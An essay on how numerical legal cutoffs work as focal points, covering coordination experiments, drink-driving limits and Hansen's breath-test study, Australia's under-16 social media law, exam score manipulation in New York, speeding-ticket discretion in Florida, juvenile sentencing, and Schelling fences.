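Schelling expected people to accept an unfavourable focal point when failing to match would be worse for them. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) found that this often does not happen. Participants imagined playing with a University of Chicago student, with each player choosing between two Chicago skyscrapers, the famous Sears Tower and the less famous AT&T Building. When both players would receive the same amount for meeting at either one, 90 per cent of the 60 participants chose the Sears Tower. At that rate, two randomly chosen players would meet 82 per cent of the time.

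The experimenters then made the payoffs unequal, so that one player would get $101 and the other $100, depending on where they met. Only 60 per cent of 99 participants now chose the Sears Tower. Two players who each choose it at that rate will meet 52 per cent of the time, barely more often than if they had tossed coins, so the one-dollar difference greatly reduced their chance of getting even $100.

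*The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* considers one possible explanation, that people reason only a step or two ahead. Suppose I think you will go to the building that pays you the extra dollar, so I go there to meet you. If you reason the same way about me, you go to the building that pays me more, and we miss each other. This can happen even if neither of us is greedy. When the payoffs are equal, there is no extra dollar to think about, so we both go to the famous building.

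Schelling's own figures suggest the same problem. About 86 per cent of his respondents called heads when the payoffs were equal. When matching on heads paid one player $3 and the other $2, and matching on tails paid the reverse, the share fell to about 70 per cent, or 31 of 44. He emphasized that this was still much better than chance, which is true, but the drop would reduce the expected rate of matching from roughly 76 to 58 per cent.

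Larger stakes do not seem to help people coordinate when their payoffs are unequal. In experiments by Parravano and Poulsen (2015), higher stakes led more people to choose the salient option when payoffs were equal, but did not change how often they made matching choices when payoffs were unequal.

The skyscraper results contradict a prediction in McAdams and Nadler's 2008 article. They imagined paying one player $100 for matching on an odd number and $99 for matching on an even one, with the reverse for the other player, and thought such a trivial conflict should not matter. Their prediction could still hold for numbers, because a player who refuses to write down 1 has to choose among infinitely many others, none of which the partner is likely to guess, whereas a player who rejects the Sears Tower has only one alternative. Most legal cutoffs also lie on scales with many possible values,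 so refusing the obvious one may be less attractive than it was in the experiment.

One skyscraper stood out only because it was more famous, and nobody recommended either of them. The players with the spinner faced a much larger conflict, $2 against nothing, and the message still changed their choices. So people who disagree about the best number probably need an explicit announcement, and they can't safely rely only on a number being round.

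### Known and uncertain thresholds

A number can also make coordination possible where there would otherwise be none. Suppose ten people will each lose $50 unless they contribute a total of $100 to a common fund. If the other nine have given $90 between them, the tenth can avoid a $50 loss by giving $10. Everyone giving $10 is an equilibrium, so the group only has to coordinate on it. (Nobody giving anything is an equilibrium as well, because $10 from one person would achieve nothing.)

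If the required total is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $200, an extra $10 reduces the chance of the loss by five percentage points. That reduction is worth $25 to the group but only $2.50 to the person who pays the $10. Uncertainty about the total therefore turns a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each member does better by keeping the money.

In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how uncertainty about a threshold for collective loss affected groups playing for money. Groups that knew the threshold generally avoided the loss, while groups that were uncertain about it mostly did not.

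The players in the experiment had a strong reason to reach the known threshold, because they would suffer a real loss if they fell just short. Crossing an arbitrary cutoff causes no comparable loss. A driver who does 66 under a limit of 65 is hardly more likely to crash, and everyone knows it. A legislature can attach a fine to 66, but the fine then accounts for much of the compliance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that governments can get people to cooperate just by replacing a vague danger with an exact number.

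### Coordination and restraint

A cutoff can rely on expectations alone if people would keep to it knowing that everyone else does. Nobody wants to be the only driver on the left side of the road, so the rule about which side to use needs very little enforcement once people know it.

Choosing a driving speed is only partly a coordination problem. In heavy traffic, a driver who goes much faster than everyone else has to keep changing lanes, and one who goes much slower becomes an obstacle, so most drivers have some reason to stay close to a common speed. On an empty road, a driver has nobody to match. Rudy Stanko, driving through eastern Montana early on a Sunday morning, would have had little reason to slow down merely because other people expected drivers to do 65. McAdams and Nadler regard traffic as a typical coordination problem, but they mention speeding as an obvious example of people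 breaking traffic rules.

Drinking ages mainly restrain people who would gain by breaking the law. A 17-year-old who wants a beer doesn't want it any less because other 17-year-olds are obeying. This is closer to the version of the cat dispute in which insisting was always the better choice. In that version, telling people about the law made almost no difference.

A drinking age can help adults coordinate. Parents may find it easier to refuse their children alcohol if they expect their children's friends' parents to refuse it until the same age. A bar owner has less reason to refuse, because it means losing a sale, so the law usually has to threaten the owner with a penalty, and the owner then has to check customers' ages.

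## How much depends on being able to check the number cheaply?

A bar owner who has to turn away under-age customers can ask for a driving licence, read the date of birth and decide within seconds. If the law instead banned selling beer to anyone too immature to handle it, the owner would have nothing to read. Four things make a number easy to check, and a cutoff can have some of them without the others:

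- *Low cost.* Officials can measure the quantity quickly, so they can check many people.
- *Agreement.* Two people who measure the same case get the same reading, which leaves them little to argue about.
- *Resistance to falsification.* People can't easily change the reading without changing the thing it measures.
- *Advance knowledge.* People can find out their own reading before they act, so anyone who wants to obey can do so.

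The table applies these to two numbers and to the vaguer qualities that the numbers stand in for.

| | Date of birth | Maturity | Speed on radar | Dangerous driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | Seconds, with an identity card | An interview or test for each person | Seconds, from the roadside | Witnesses and a hearing |
| **Agreement** | Everyone reads the same date | Assessors may disagree | Working devices agree closely | Officers and juries may disagree |
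| **Falsification** | Takes a forged or borrowed card | Applicants can rehearse their answers | Hard, except by slowing down | Drivers can dispute how bad the conditions were |
| **Advance knowledge** | Years ahead | Only after the assessment | From the speedometer | Only after someone else decides |

A bar owner can check a customer's date of birth at almost no cost, partly because governments have already paid to register births and issue identity cards.

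### From impairment to a reading

Drink-driving laws at first had the same problem that a maturity test would have. Hansen (2015) recounts in *Punishment and Deterrence* that police who suspected a driver was drunk relied mainly on roadside sobriety tests and their own experience. The first breathalysers, in 1956, gave them a cheap and reasonably accurate measure of *blood alcohol content* (BAC). A BAC of 0.08 means 0.08 grams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood.

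Many American states then wrote a blood alcohol limit into the offence. If a driver's reading was above the limit, prosecutors no longer had to show that alcohol had affected that driver. The early limits were lenient, at 0.15. States gradually lowered them to 0.10, which Hansen calls a focal point of the 1980s, and then to 0.08 around the turn of the century.

A breath test is hard to falsify but easy to refuse, so most states punish a refusal in the same way as a conviction for drunk driving. Even so, about one in six drivers in Washington State refuse when police ask them to take the test.

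The BAC limit is the hardest for people to know in advance whether they are obeying. A driver can keep a car at 64 mph under a limit of 65, but a drinker can't reliably stop at 0.079, because the level depends on food, hydration, metabolism and drinking speed. Personal breathalysers are also much less consistent than official ones. Someone who wants to be sure of obeying the law therefore has to stay well below the limit.

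### Drivers just above and just below 0.08

Hansen used this uncertainty to test whether the limit changes behaviour. Drivers who test at 0.079 and 0.081 are about equally drunk, and it is mostly luck which side of the limit they fall on. But in Washington, a first conviction at 0.081 brings a penalty of at least $865.50, a day in jail or two weeks of home confinement, and a 90-day licence suspension. If drivers just above the limit reoffend less than drivers just below it, the sanctions are probably why.

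Economists call this a *regression discontinuity design*. Hansen fitted one line to the reoffending rates of drivers below the limit and another to the rates of those above it:

reoffending = a + bD + cx + dxD

Here x is the driver's BAC minus 0.08, and D is 1 for drivers at or over the limit and 0 for the rest. The coefficients c and d let the slope differ on the two sides of the limit. The coefficient that matters is b, the gap between the two lines at the limit.

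Hansen had records of 512,964 Washington breath tests. The main estimate uses 95,111 of them, from 1999 to 2007, with readings between 0.03 and 0.13. Hansen counted a driver as reoffending if, within four years, police stopped the driver again on suspicion of drunk driving and the driver took or refused another test.

About one in ten drivers just below the limit reoffended. Being just above it reduced the rate by about 2 percentage points, which Hansen reports as a 17 per cent reduction. Among drivers with an earlier test on record, the reduction was 4 to 5 points. Washington's penalties rise again at 0.15, and crossing that second cutoff reduced reoffending by about one more point.

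The comparison would fail if cautious drivers could keep their readings just under 0.08, because the group below the limit would then be more cautious than the group above it. Hansen found no unusual number of readings on either side of the limit, and the two groups had similar ages, shares of men and accident rates.

The study is good evidence that a cutoff can change behaviour even though nothing important changes at the exact number. It does not compare a numerical limit with the older offence of driving while impaired, so we can't tell from it how much of the benefit comes from having a number. It also covers only people the police had already caught, so it doesn't show whether the limit leads other people to drink less before driving.

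### Allowing for error

Close to a cutoff, even a small measurement error can change the legal result. Washington therefore takes two independent breath readings, and only the lower one counts. The two are usually close. Half of the differences that Hansen reports fall between −0.003 and 0.004. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, this implies that a single reading has a standard deviation of about 0.0037, which gives the following chances:

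| True BAC | Chance that one reading is 0.08 or more | Chance that both readings are |
|---|---|---|
| 0.076 | 14% | 2% |
| 0.078 | 29% | 9% |
| 0.080 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.084 | 86% | 74% |

Counting only the lower of the two readings protects most drivers who are slightly under the limit. It also lets a driver at 0.084 escape about one time in four instead of one time in seven. It doesn't correct an error that both readings share, such as one from a machine that always reads too high.

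Another method is to subtract a fixed margin. Suppose a court has only one reading and wants less than a one-in-a-hundred chance of convicting a driver whose true level was just under 0.08. On the same assumptions, it would have to ignore any reading below about 0.089.

Police can do the same with speed. If a radar gun is accurate to within 2 mph and the limit is 65, officers who ticket only at readings of 68 and above will never ticket a driver who was obeying the law. This margin applies to every driver, unlike the favour an officer does by writing down a lower speed. But once drivers learn about it, some will treat 67 as the limit, and punishment starts just as abruptly and arbitrarily at 68 as it would at 66.

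Margins do little harm when the error is small compared with the range of sensible cutoffs, but much more when it is large. Suppose software estimates ages from photographs with a standard deviation of 1.5 years (an invented figure). A website would have to demand an estimated age of about 19 and a half to keep the chance of passing a child just under 16 below one in a hundred. Roughly 95 per cent of 17-year-olds would then fail and need some other proof of age.

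### An exact age that is hard to read

Australia now has this difficulty nationally. Since 10 December 2025, its law has required certain social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent children under 16 from having accounts. The online safety regulator, eSafety, initially focused on ten platforms, including Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Children and parents face no punishment, but companies can be fined up to A$99 million, according to The Straits Times' *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step, says government*.

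The cutoff is as exact as a drinking age, and every child knows which side of it they are on. But a platform deals with millions of people it never meets, and it usually has only the date of birth they typed in. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) describes several ways to do better:

- Software can estimate age from a photograph of the user's face.
- Software can infer age from how someone uses an account.
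- The app store on a phone can pass on the age range associated with the device.
- A bank or an identity document can confirm the user's age.

eSafety recommends combining these, with a stronger check whenever a weaker one leaves doubt. It does not accept a self-declared age as enough. Facial estimates work well for people much older or younger than 16, but they make more mistakes close to 16, where the law needs them most.

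Some platforms made the mistakes worse by letting users try again, in some cases ten times or more, when good practice is no more than five. If a 15-year-old has a 20 per cent chance of passing each time and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing at least once is 67 per cent after five attempts and 89 per cent after ten. The real figures would be lower because the same face will tend to get similar estimates. Washington counts the lower of two readings to protect drivers from a false result, whereas these platforms in effect counted the highest estimate a child received.

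Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, and over 300,000 more by March 2026, according to the first official figures. Australia has only 2.5 million people aged 8 to 15, the eSafety commissioner noted in a post quoted in Biometric Update's *Australian age assurance law prompts removal of 4.7m underage accounts*. But one child can have several accounts, some of them unused, and eSafety warned against treating the totals as a measure of compliance.

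Surveys of children show a much smaller change. In eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the share of 10- to 15-year-olds with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 per cent just before the law took effect to 42.1 per cent three months later. The share using social media with or without an account fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent, according to Khaama Press's *Kids Are Getting Around Australia's Social Media Ban*.

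Independent researchers found much the same. *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) surveyed adolescents before the law took effect and followed up 408 of them about three months afterwards. More than 85 per cent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts. Two-thirds of these users had faced an age check, most often a request to state their age. The researchers recruited largely through parents rather than at random, and two-thirds of the participants lived in New South Wales. A commercial survey reported in AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) found that 78 per cent of under-16s still had access.

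Barnes and colleagues also used Hansen's design, comparing adolescents just under 16 with those just over. They found no clear jump in daily use at 16, but the estimate came from only 87 people, and its confidence interval of −92 to +83 percentage points is compatible with almost any effect. The simpler before-and-after figures are consistent with a modest effect, since daily use fell from 78 to 69 per cent among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80 to 89 per cent among those aged 16 and over.

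### A clear number and a clear reading

A *clear number* sets the cutoff, and a *clear reading* shows which side of it a person is on. A clear number is easy to write into a law, but a clear reading may require machines, records and the cooperation of people who would rather not know the result. Montana's daytime drivers could read their speed on the speedometer but had no numerical limit to compare it with. Australian platforms have a minimum age to apply but often lack a clear reading of a user's age.

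The government's lawyer, Stephen Lloyd, told the country's High Court in November 2026 that it was unclear whether weak technology or the platforms' failure to use it explained the non-compliance. Children's answers to eSafety suggest that the platforms' failure is the more likely explanation. Among those who still had accounts, 50.2 per cent said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and only 18.2 per cent said that a platform had wrongly estimated it. Platforms have a reason not to check ages because they lose users when they do, much as a bar owner loses sales by checking cards.

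The fines are supposed to outweigh that loss, but the duty they enforce is a standard. To win a case, eSafety has to show that a platform's systems were not reasonable, and finding children on the platform isn't enough. By March 2026 it had sent 23 legally binding demands for information and opened five investigations. So although the age limit is a rule, the companies applying it face the same kind of uncertainty as Montana's drivers did.

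More accurate age checks would also burden people the law does not restrict, because a platform cannot identify under-16s without checking some adults. According to Khaama Press, three researchers have warned that tougher checks could force more people to hand over sensitive identity documents.

An announced number may have some effect even when hardly anyone checks it. In eSafety's survey, the share of children who thought most children their age used social media fell from 85.1 to 74.0 per cent. The share of parents who felt pressure to conform to what other parents allowed fell from 22.6 to 17.3 per cent. The focal point theory would predict both changes if the age of 16 helps parents coordinate. But the share of parents who didn't know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3 to 33.3 per cent, so some of the apparent change may just be children hiding their use better.

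### The temptation to regulate what is easy to count

Easy measurement can also lead lawmakers to the wrong target. A breathalyser measures alcohol, but the danger comes from impaired driving, which tiredness or drugs may also cause. Two people with the same blood alcohol concentration may drive very differently. If police and legislators concentrate on what is easy to measure, they may neglect other dangers that are just as serious.

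In the break-even formula for rules and standards, cheaper checking lowers r, the cost of deciding a case under the rule, but does not change e, the extra harm from the rule's mistakes. If a new device cuts the cost of deciding a case from $50 to $10, but lawmakers adopt a cruder measure to use it and the added mistakes do $100 of harm per case, society loses a net $60 each time.

BAC probably passes this test, because alcohol is a major cause of impaired driving and the measurement is good. American states still have an offence of driving while impaired, which can cover a dangerous driver who is under the limit. Montana similarly now combines a maximum speed with a duty to drive prudently.

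But even with a good measure, people can focus too much on the cutoff. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board has proposed lowering the blood alcohol concentration (BAC) limit for drivers from 0.08 to 0.05. In the abstract of his working paper, Hansen argues that this would save relatively few lives, and that penalties that keep rising with BAC would do more to deter the drivers most likely to be in fatal crashes. The average BAC of drunk drivers in Washington's fatal-accident records is about 0.16, twice the present limit. Breathalysers already measure how far over the limit a driver is, so courts could scale penalties to BAC without any new measurement.

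The objection is stronger against Australia's age limit. Platforms can count accounts, but children can watch much of the same content without an account. Critics want governments to regulate addictive design and data collection instead. These are closer to the source of the harm but much harder to reduce to a number.

In November 2026 Australia also passed a law without a numerical cutoff. *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026) reports that the law requires internet companies to act against harmful content and features, with fines of up to 5 per cent of global turnover. Jenny Duxbury, head of the industry group DIGI, complained that the law was too vague for businesses to know how to comply.

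## Why do flat rules withstand pleas for exceptions?

Even when a cutoff is clear and reliably measured, people on the wrong side of it can ask for an exception. A customer who turns 18 at midnight can ask for a beer at 11 p.m., and a student one point short of a pass mark can ask the examiner to look again. Such requests are often reasonable because nothing important changes at the exact number, so an official who refuses them all will sometimes refuse people who deserve an exception.

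### What it costs to be open to persuasion

*Bargaining costs, influence costs, and the organization of economic activity* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) analyzes a similar problem inside firms. If a manager can decide who gets a promotion or a better office, employees will spend time trying to sway the manager. *Influence costs* are this effort and the bad decisions that result. Some of the cost arises even if the manager is honest and nobody's arguments change the outcome, because the employees have already spent the time.

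Suppose ten airline employees want Christmas Day off and the airline can spare five. If the manager decides by listening to each person's reasons, and each employee spends six hours preparing and arguing a case, they spend sixty hours in total and five still have to work. A rule that people take turns by year also gives five people the day off, and it takes almost no time. The rule will sometimes give the day to people who care less about Christmas, but that loss may well be smaller than the loss of sixty hours.

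Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, concludes that organizations should limit discretion especially when a decision matters a lot to the people competing over it but little to the organization. Many pleas for exceptions to a cutoff involve decisions of this kind. Whether a particular 17-year-old gets a driving licence this month or next matters a great deal to him but hardly affects road safety, so he has reason to put far more effort into persuading an official than the decision is worth to anyone else.

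The theory is about firms, and pleading has some value both there and in public offices. Applicants often know things that the official does not, and an official who never listens never learns them. A flat rule is worth having only if this lost information is worth less than the effort and distortion the rule prevents.

### Following a rule against its purpose

As the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), a rule affects officials' decisions only if they follow it in some cases where its purpose alone would call for a different decision. Officials therefore can't keep the benefits of a fixed number while setting it aside whenever its purpose clearly calls for an exception. Suppose the purpose of a 65 mph limit is safety, and an officer tickets drivers above 65 only when she judges that their speed was unsafe. If she would let the same drivers go under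 a law against unsafe driving, the number has not affected any of her decisions.

It seems irrational to follow a rule when you can see that breaking it would do more good. Schauer accepted that there is a real tension between a legislature, which may have good reason to want officers to enforce the limit without exception, and an individual officer, who has good reason to make one. But if the legislature allows exceptions, officers will make the ones they believe are correct, whether or not they are, and drivers will try to influence what they believe.

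### A thousand people near an age limit

Suppose 1,000 people, all within six months of their 18th birthday, want a licence that only mature people should have. Of the 500 who are over 18, 300 are mature, and of the 500 who are under 18, 200 are. A flat cutoff at 18 gives the wrong result for 400 people, because it refuses the 200 mature people under 18 and admits the 200 immature people over 18.

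Now suppose a panel interviews everyone instead. One applicant in five has had coaching, and coaching is equally common whatever a person's age or maturity. The panel wrongly refuses 5 per cent of mature applicants who have had coaching and 40 per cent of those who haven't. It wrongly admits 60 per cent of immature applicants who have had coaching and 15 per cent of those who haven't. (All these figures are invented.)

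| Group | Mistakes under the flat cutoff | Mistakes by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mature, coached | 40 refused | 5 refused |
| 400 mature, not coached | 160 refused | 160 refused |
| 100 immature, coached | 40 admitted | 60 admitted |
| 400 immature, not coached | 160 admitted | 60 admitted |
| **All 1,000** | **400** | **285** |

The panel makes 115 fewer mistakes. But mature applicants with coaching are now almost certain to get a licence, while those without it still face the 40 per cent chance of refusal that both groups had under the flat cutoff.

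The other applicants will notice this and start paying for coaching too. If an interview costs $200 and coaching costs $500, the panel at first costs $300,000, or about $2,600 for each mistake it avoids. If everyone gets coaching and the panel's error rates for coached applicants stay the same, it refuses 25 mature people and admits 300 immature ones. That is only 75 fewer mistakes than the flat cutoff makes, at a cost of $700,000, or about $9,300 for each mistake avoided.

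Whether that is too much depends on how bad the mistakes are. A mature applicant refused under the flat cutoff will get a licence within six months anyway, so $9,300 looks like too much to pay, though it might be worth it if the mistake were permanent.

### Graders who knew their students

New York's high school exit exams, the Regents Examinations, show what can happen when officials apply a cutoff to people they know. Students needed 65 points out of 100 on five core exams for a Regents diploma, and for some years they could get a lesser diploma with 55. Teachers at the student's own school graded the exams, which included essays and other questions that left graders room for judgement.

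In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) examined about 1.6 million core exams that New York City students took between 2004 and 2010. They fitted a smooth curve to the scores away from the two cutoffs and used it to estimate how many students should have scored near each one. Far fewer than expected scored just below the cutoffs, and far more scored at or just above them. They estimate that teachers raised about 44 per cent of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just short, or roughly 6 per cent of all the exams.

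A student's chance of getting this help depended on the school. Teachers raised about a quarter of near misses at some schools and more than half at others. Within the same school, near-miss students with many absences or a behavioural violation were less likely to benefit, which suggests that teachers considered what they knew about each student.

Pressure on schools doesn't seem to explain the practice. It was more common before New York began grading schools on their exam results, and a trial of bonuses for teachers did not increase it. Dee and colleagues think that many teachers wanted to spare students the consequences of barely failing. The study contains no evidence that students pleaded with them. Influence costs in the strict sense may therefore have been small, but personal knowledge of the students still affected how teachers applied the passing score.

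After newspapers reported the pattern in 2011, the state stopped schools from re-scoring exams just below the cutoff. In 2012, some schools also began sending their exams to central locations, where teachers from other schools graded them. The table gives the estimated share of scores just below 65 that graders raised each June.

| | Schools that centralized in 2012 | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
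| **2010**, before the reforms | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| **2011**, no re-scoring | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| **2012**, central grading in the first group only | 0.4% | 12.3% |

By June 2013, when every school used central grading, the practice had disappeared, even though the cutoff had not changed. The second reform worked by giving the decision to people who did not know the students, but nobody can tell from these figures whether it would have worked without the ban on re-scoring.

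Having a teacher raise their score increased students' chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points. But it reduced their chance of completing the requirements for an advanced diploma by about 10 points, apparently because students who should have retaken a course moved on without understanding it. Teachers did not favour disadvantaged students among those close to the cutoff, but disadvantaged students were more likely to be close to it. In an earlier draft, Dee and colleagues (2016) estimated that the gap in graduation rates between black and white students would have been about 5 per cent larger without the inflated scores. So a biased exception can still narrow a gap between groups, and ending it can hurt people whom the flat rule was supposed to protect.

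### Nine miles per hour over

Florida's highway patrol officers can also put drivers below a cutoff by writing down a lower speed than they measured. A ticket for 10 mph over the limit costs about $75 more than one for 9 mph over. According to EconoFact's *What Drives Racial Differences in Speeding Tickets?* (2021), over 30 per cent of drivers who got speeding tickets were charged with exactly 9 mph over, and less than 1 per cent with 8 or 10. Drivers adjusting their own speed can't explain this, because about a third of officers wrote almost no tickets for 9 mph over.

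White drivers got this discount more often. Officers charged 34 per cent of them with driving exactly 9 mph over the limit, compared with 25 per cent of minority drivers. In *A Few Bad Apples?*, Goncalves and Mello (2021) checked whether minority drivers had simply been going faster by looking at tickets from officers who never gave discounts, since those tickets should show drivers' real speeds. Minority drivers were about 1 mph faster on average, too little to account for the gap. Goncalves and Mello estimate that 42 per cent of officers discriminated.

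Pleading had some effect in Florida as well. In a draft of the study, Goncalves and Mello (2018) report that officers gave discounts based partly on how likely a driver was to contest the ticket in court, though this did not explain the racial gap. Montana's drivers had been able to argue with officers about what speed was reasonable. Florida's limit was exact, but drivers could still argue for a lower charge because officers had the power to reduce it.

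*Police Discretion and Public Safety*, the pair's later study of the same patrol, suggests that officers make the roads less safe by using their own judgement about which drivers need a heavy fine. It estimates that charging every driver the full fine would reduce reoffending by 2.2 per cent. About half of this reduction would come from fining more people heavily, and the other half from fining the right people, because officers tended to give full fines to the drivers who were most likely to reoffend but least likely to change their behaviour in response. The officers may have thought it fair to punish the worst drivers most, which is a defensible aim. But their judgement did worse on safety than a flat rule would, whereas the invented panel at least made fewer mistakes.

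A flat fine would remove only one kind of discretion, because officers would still choose whom to stop. Researchers later studied this choice using location data from Florida drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft, according to the Becker Friedman Institute. The Fines and Fees Justice Center reports that they found minority drivers were 24 to 33 per cent more likely to be stopped for speeding than white drivers travelling at the same speed.

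### When the flat rule is knowingly wrong

The case for judging people individually is much stronger in criminal sentencing, because a mistake in a prison sentence can last for life, while a wrongly refused licence applicant only has to wait. After *Roper* ended the death penalty for crimes committed before turning 18, the U.S. Supreme Court used the same age in two more decisions. *Graham v. Florida* (2010) barred life without parole for juveniles who had not killed anyone. *Miller v. Alabama* (2012) barred laws that made life without parole automatic for juveniles who had killed someone, but allowed judges to impose it after an individual hearing.

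The dissenting justices argued that age is a poor measure of how blameworthy the offender was. In *Miller*, Justice Samuel Alito gave the example of a 17½-year-old who sets off a bomb in a crowded mall. Such a person might be as responsible as any adult. Christopher Simmons, the defendant in *Roper*, had planned his murder well in advance.

The philosopher Amy Berg, in *Bright Lines in Juvenile Justice*, accepts that the age limit will get some of these people wrong and defends it anyway. A criminal trial may also reach the wrong verdict, but it could in principle get every case right. A flat age limit is certain to under-punish some offenders. Her defence, which follows the court's reasoning, has two parts:

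- Courts can't reliably tell which juveniles are as responsible as adults. Even psychiatrists do not diagnose antisocial personality disorder in juveniles, because they can't be sure that the behaviour won't pass with age.
- Punishing a juvenile too harshly is worse than punishing one too lightly, so it is better to accept the mistakes of a lenient rule.

The outcome of a hearing would also depend heavily on how well the defendant could argue his case. Berg cites research finding that juveniles are worse than young adults at understanding court procedure and reasoning about their legal strategy, and that they accept plea agreements more often. A boy who swears at the judge may be showing the immaturity that should count in his favour, but the judge may take it as a sign that he is beyond reform. At Simmons's trial, the prosecutor told the jury that the defendant's age, seventeen, should scare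 them.

Alito's bomber is still a difficulty for this argument, because a court may sometimes know that a young offender was fully responsible. Berg concedes that such cases exist. But an exception for clear cases would require judges to decide which cases are clear, and the exception would be most tempting after brutal crimes, when judgement is least reliable. The Supreme Court warned in *Roper* that a brutal enough crime could make jurors ignore the evidence of immaturity.

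Berg thinks *Miller* should also have set a flat rule, because if a hearing can't reveal a juvenile's true culpability in the other cases, it can't in a murder case either. Later events give her some support. By 2017, twenty states and the District of Columbia had banned life without parole for juveniles, while prosecutors were seeking it again in more than half of resentencing hearings in Michigan and just under a third in Louisiana. A juvenile's prospects therefore depended heavily on the state, though these figures don't establish who was right.

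Her defence doesn't extend to every flat rule. Mandatory minimum sentences also prevent judges from considering individual circumstances, but the mistakes they cause are overly harsh sentences. Berg mentions a drug dealer who got 738 months after carrying a gun that he never used or displayed, while a terrorist who set off a bomb in a public place got 235 months. If punishing too much is worse than punishing too little, the argument for a flat ban on harsh sentences for juveniles is also an argument against a flat requirement of harsh sentences for adults.

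### Exceptions that stay small

Few legal systems refuse every exception, and some exceptions attract very little pleading. The amount of pleading depends mostly on how many people think they have a chance. Suppose an exception to an age limit is worth $2,000 to an applicant, and a petition costs $100 in time and paperwork. Petitioning is then worthwhile for anyone with more than a 5 per cent chance of success.

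If the only ground for an exception is a medical condition that a hospital record can prove, and 20 applicants have it, they will petition at a total cost of $2,000. The other 980 have no reason to try. If officials add "other compelling circumstances" and grant one petition in ten, everyone has a reason to apply. The 1,000 petitions then cost $100,000, and officials have to read them all. A $200 fee could discourage petitions, but then the people most likely to apply would be those who could most easily afford it.

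An exception is therefore safer if it depends on a fact that is about as easy to check as the number itself. Montana, for example, allows drivers an extra 10 mph when they overtake in a marked passing zone. A driver qualifies only by overtaking there, whatever their excuse for speeding.

Even a narrow procedure can go wrong if it corrects errors in only one direction. Before 2011, New York required teachers to re-score maths and science exams with marks from 60 to 64, supposedly to check their accuracy. But a student who had wrongly received 66 got no second look, so graders could correct errors that had hurt students but not those that had helped them. The rule also created a new cutoff at 60, since an exam marked 59 was not re-scored. Re-scoring every exam from 60 to 69, with graders who knew neither the student nor the first mark, would have been a fairer check on accuracy.

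Another possibility is to allow individual judgement on only one side of the cutoff. Berg prefers a proposal by the legal scholar Kelsey Shust to *Miller*'s hearings. Under it, courts would always treat offenders under 18 as less culpable, and would presume the same of those up to 25 unless the evidence showed otherwise. Berg warns that adding more and more refinements eventually leads back to case-by-case judgement. She also thinks people are unlikely to accept rules with a great many exceptions, partly because they can see how tempting it would be to squeeze a case into one of them. Shust's proposal would remove that temptation for defendants under 18, because lawyers would gain nothing by arguing about their maturity, though they could still argue at length about a 22-year-old's.

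## What keeps the number from being moved, and when is it moved?

A driver could campaign to raise a 65 mph limit to 66 for everyone, instead of asking for a personal exception. This is harder to refuse, because it involves no favours or hearings and there is little reason to prefer 65 to 66. But a legislature that agrees will have no better reason to refuse 67. People often oppose a small change because they fear it will lead to others, and whether they are right depends on how much more likely the first change makes the later ones.

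### A pacifist and a hundred pills

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), the essayist Scott Alexander imagines someone offering Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. Gandhi would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone, and he could give the money to charity, so he accepts. He then gets the same offer again.

Suppose Gandhi is always comfortable with becoming up to five points less pacifist than he currently is, but no more. The original Gandhi would like to take five pills and stop at 95 per cent. But when he decides about the sixth pill, he measures from 95, so 94 seems fine to him, and he would happily go down to 90. At 90, he would happily go down to 85. He never takes a pill that seems dangerous to him at the time, but after a hundred he has $100 million and no objection to murder.

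He could refuse the first pill, but then he would give up $5 million he could have had at an acceptable risk. Alexander suggests that he commit himself to a limit of five pills before he starts, because after five he would rather put the limit at ten. He could swear to keep to five, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Such a limit is a *Schelling fence*, a focal point that people commit in advance to defend against step-by-step change.

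The story depends on each pill changing the person who decides whether to take the next one. A legislature that raises a speed limit from 65 to 66 has the same members the next day, with the same opinions about 75. If one small change in the law leads to another, it must do so in some other way.

### Bright lines in self-control

The psychiatrist George Ainslie studied a similar problem in ordinary self-control, where people's preferences change just because time passes. In *Picoeconomics* (1992) and *Breakdown of Will* (2001), he argued that people discount future rewards *hyperbolically*, which means that a reward loses value quickly over the first short delay and more slowly after that. In the simplest version, a reward of size A that arrives after a delay D is now worth

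A / (1 + kD)

where k measures impatience. Alexander uses this idea to explain why he stays up late playing a computer game. At midnight he decides to play for ten more minutes, and at 12:10 he decides the same thing again.

Suppose that playing past midnight is worth 4, being rested at eight the next morning is worth 10, and k is 0.25 per hour. (These figures are invented.)

| When the player decides | Value of playing late | Value of going to bed |
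|---|---|---|
| 8 p.m., about tonight | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Midnight, about tonight | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Midnight, about tonight and the next two nights | 4.9 | 5.1 |

At 8 p.m. the player intends to go to bed at midnight, but at midnight he would rather keep playing. If the rewards of playing and of sleep both lost a fixed share of their value with each hour of delay, he would never change his mind like this.

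The last row shows Ainslie's explanation of willpower. A player who thinks staying up tonight means staying up the next two nights too compares three late nights with three good mornings, and goes to bed. People can therefore resist a temptation by treating each choice as a precedent for later ones. Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello found some support for this in 2001, when students became more willing to wait for larger rewards if they chose for a whole series of weeks.

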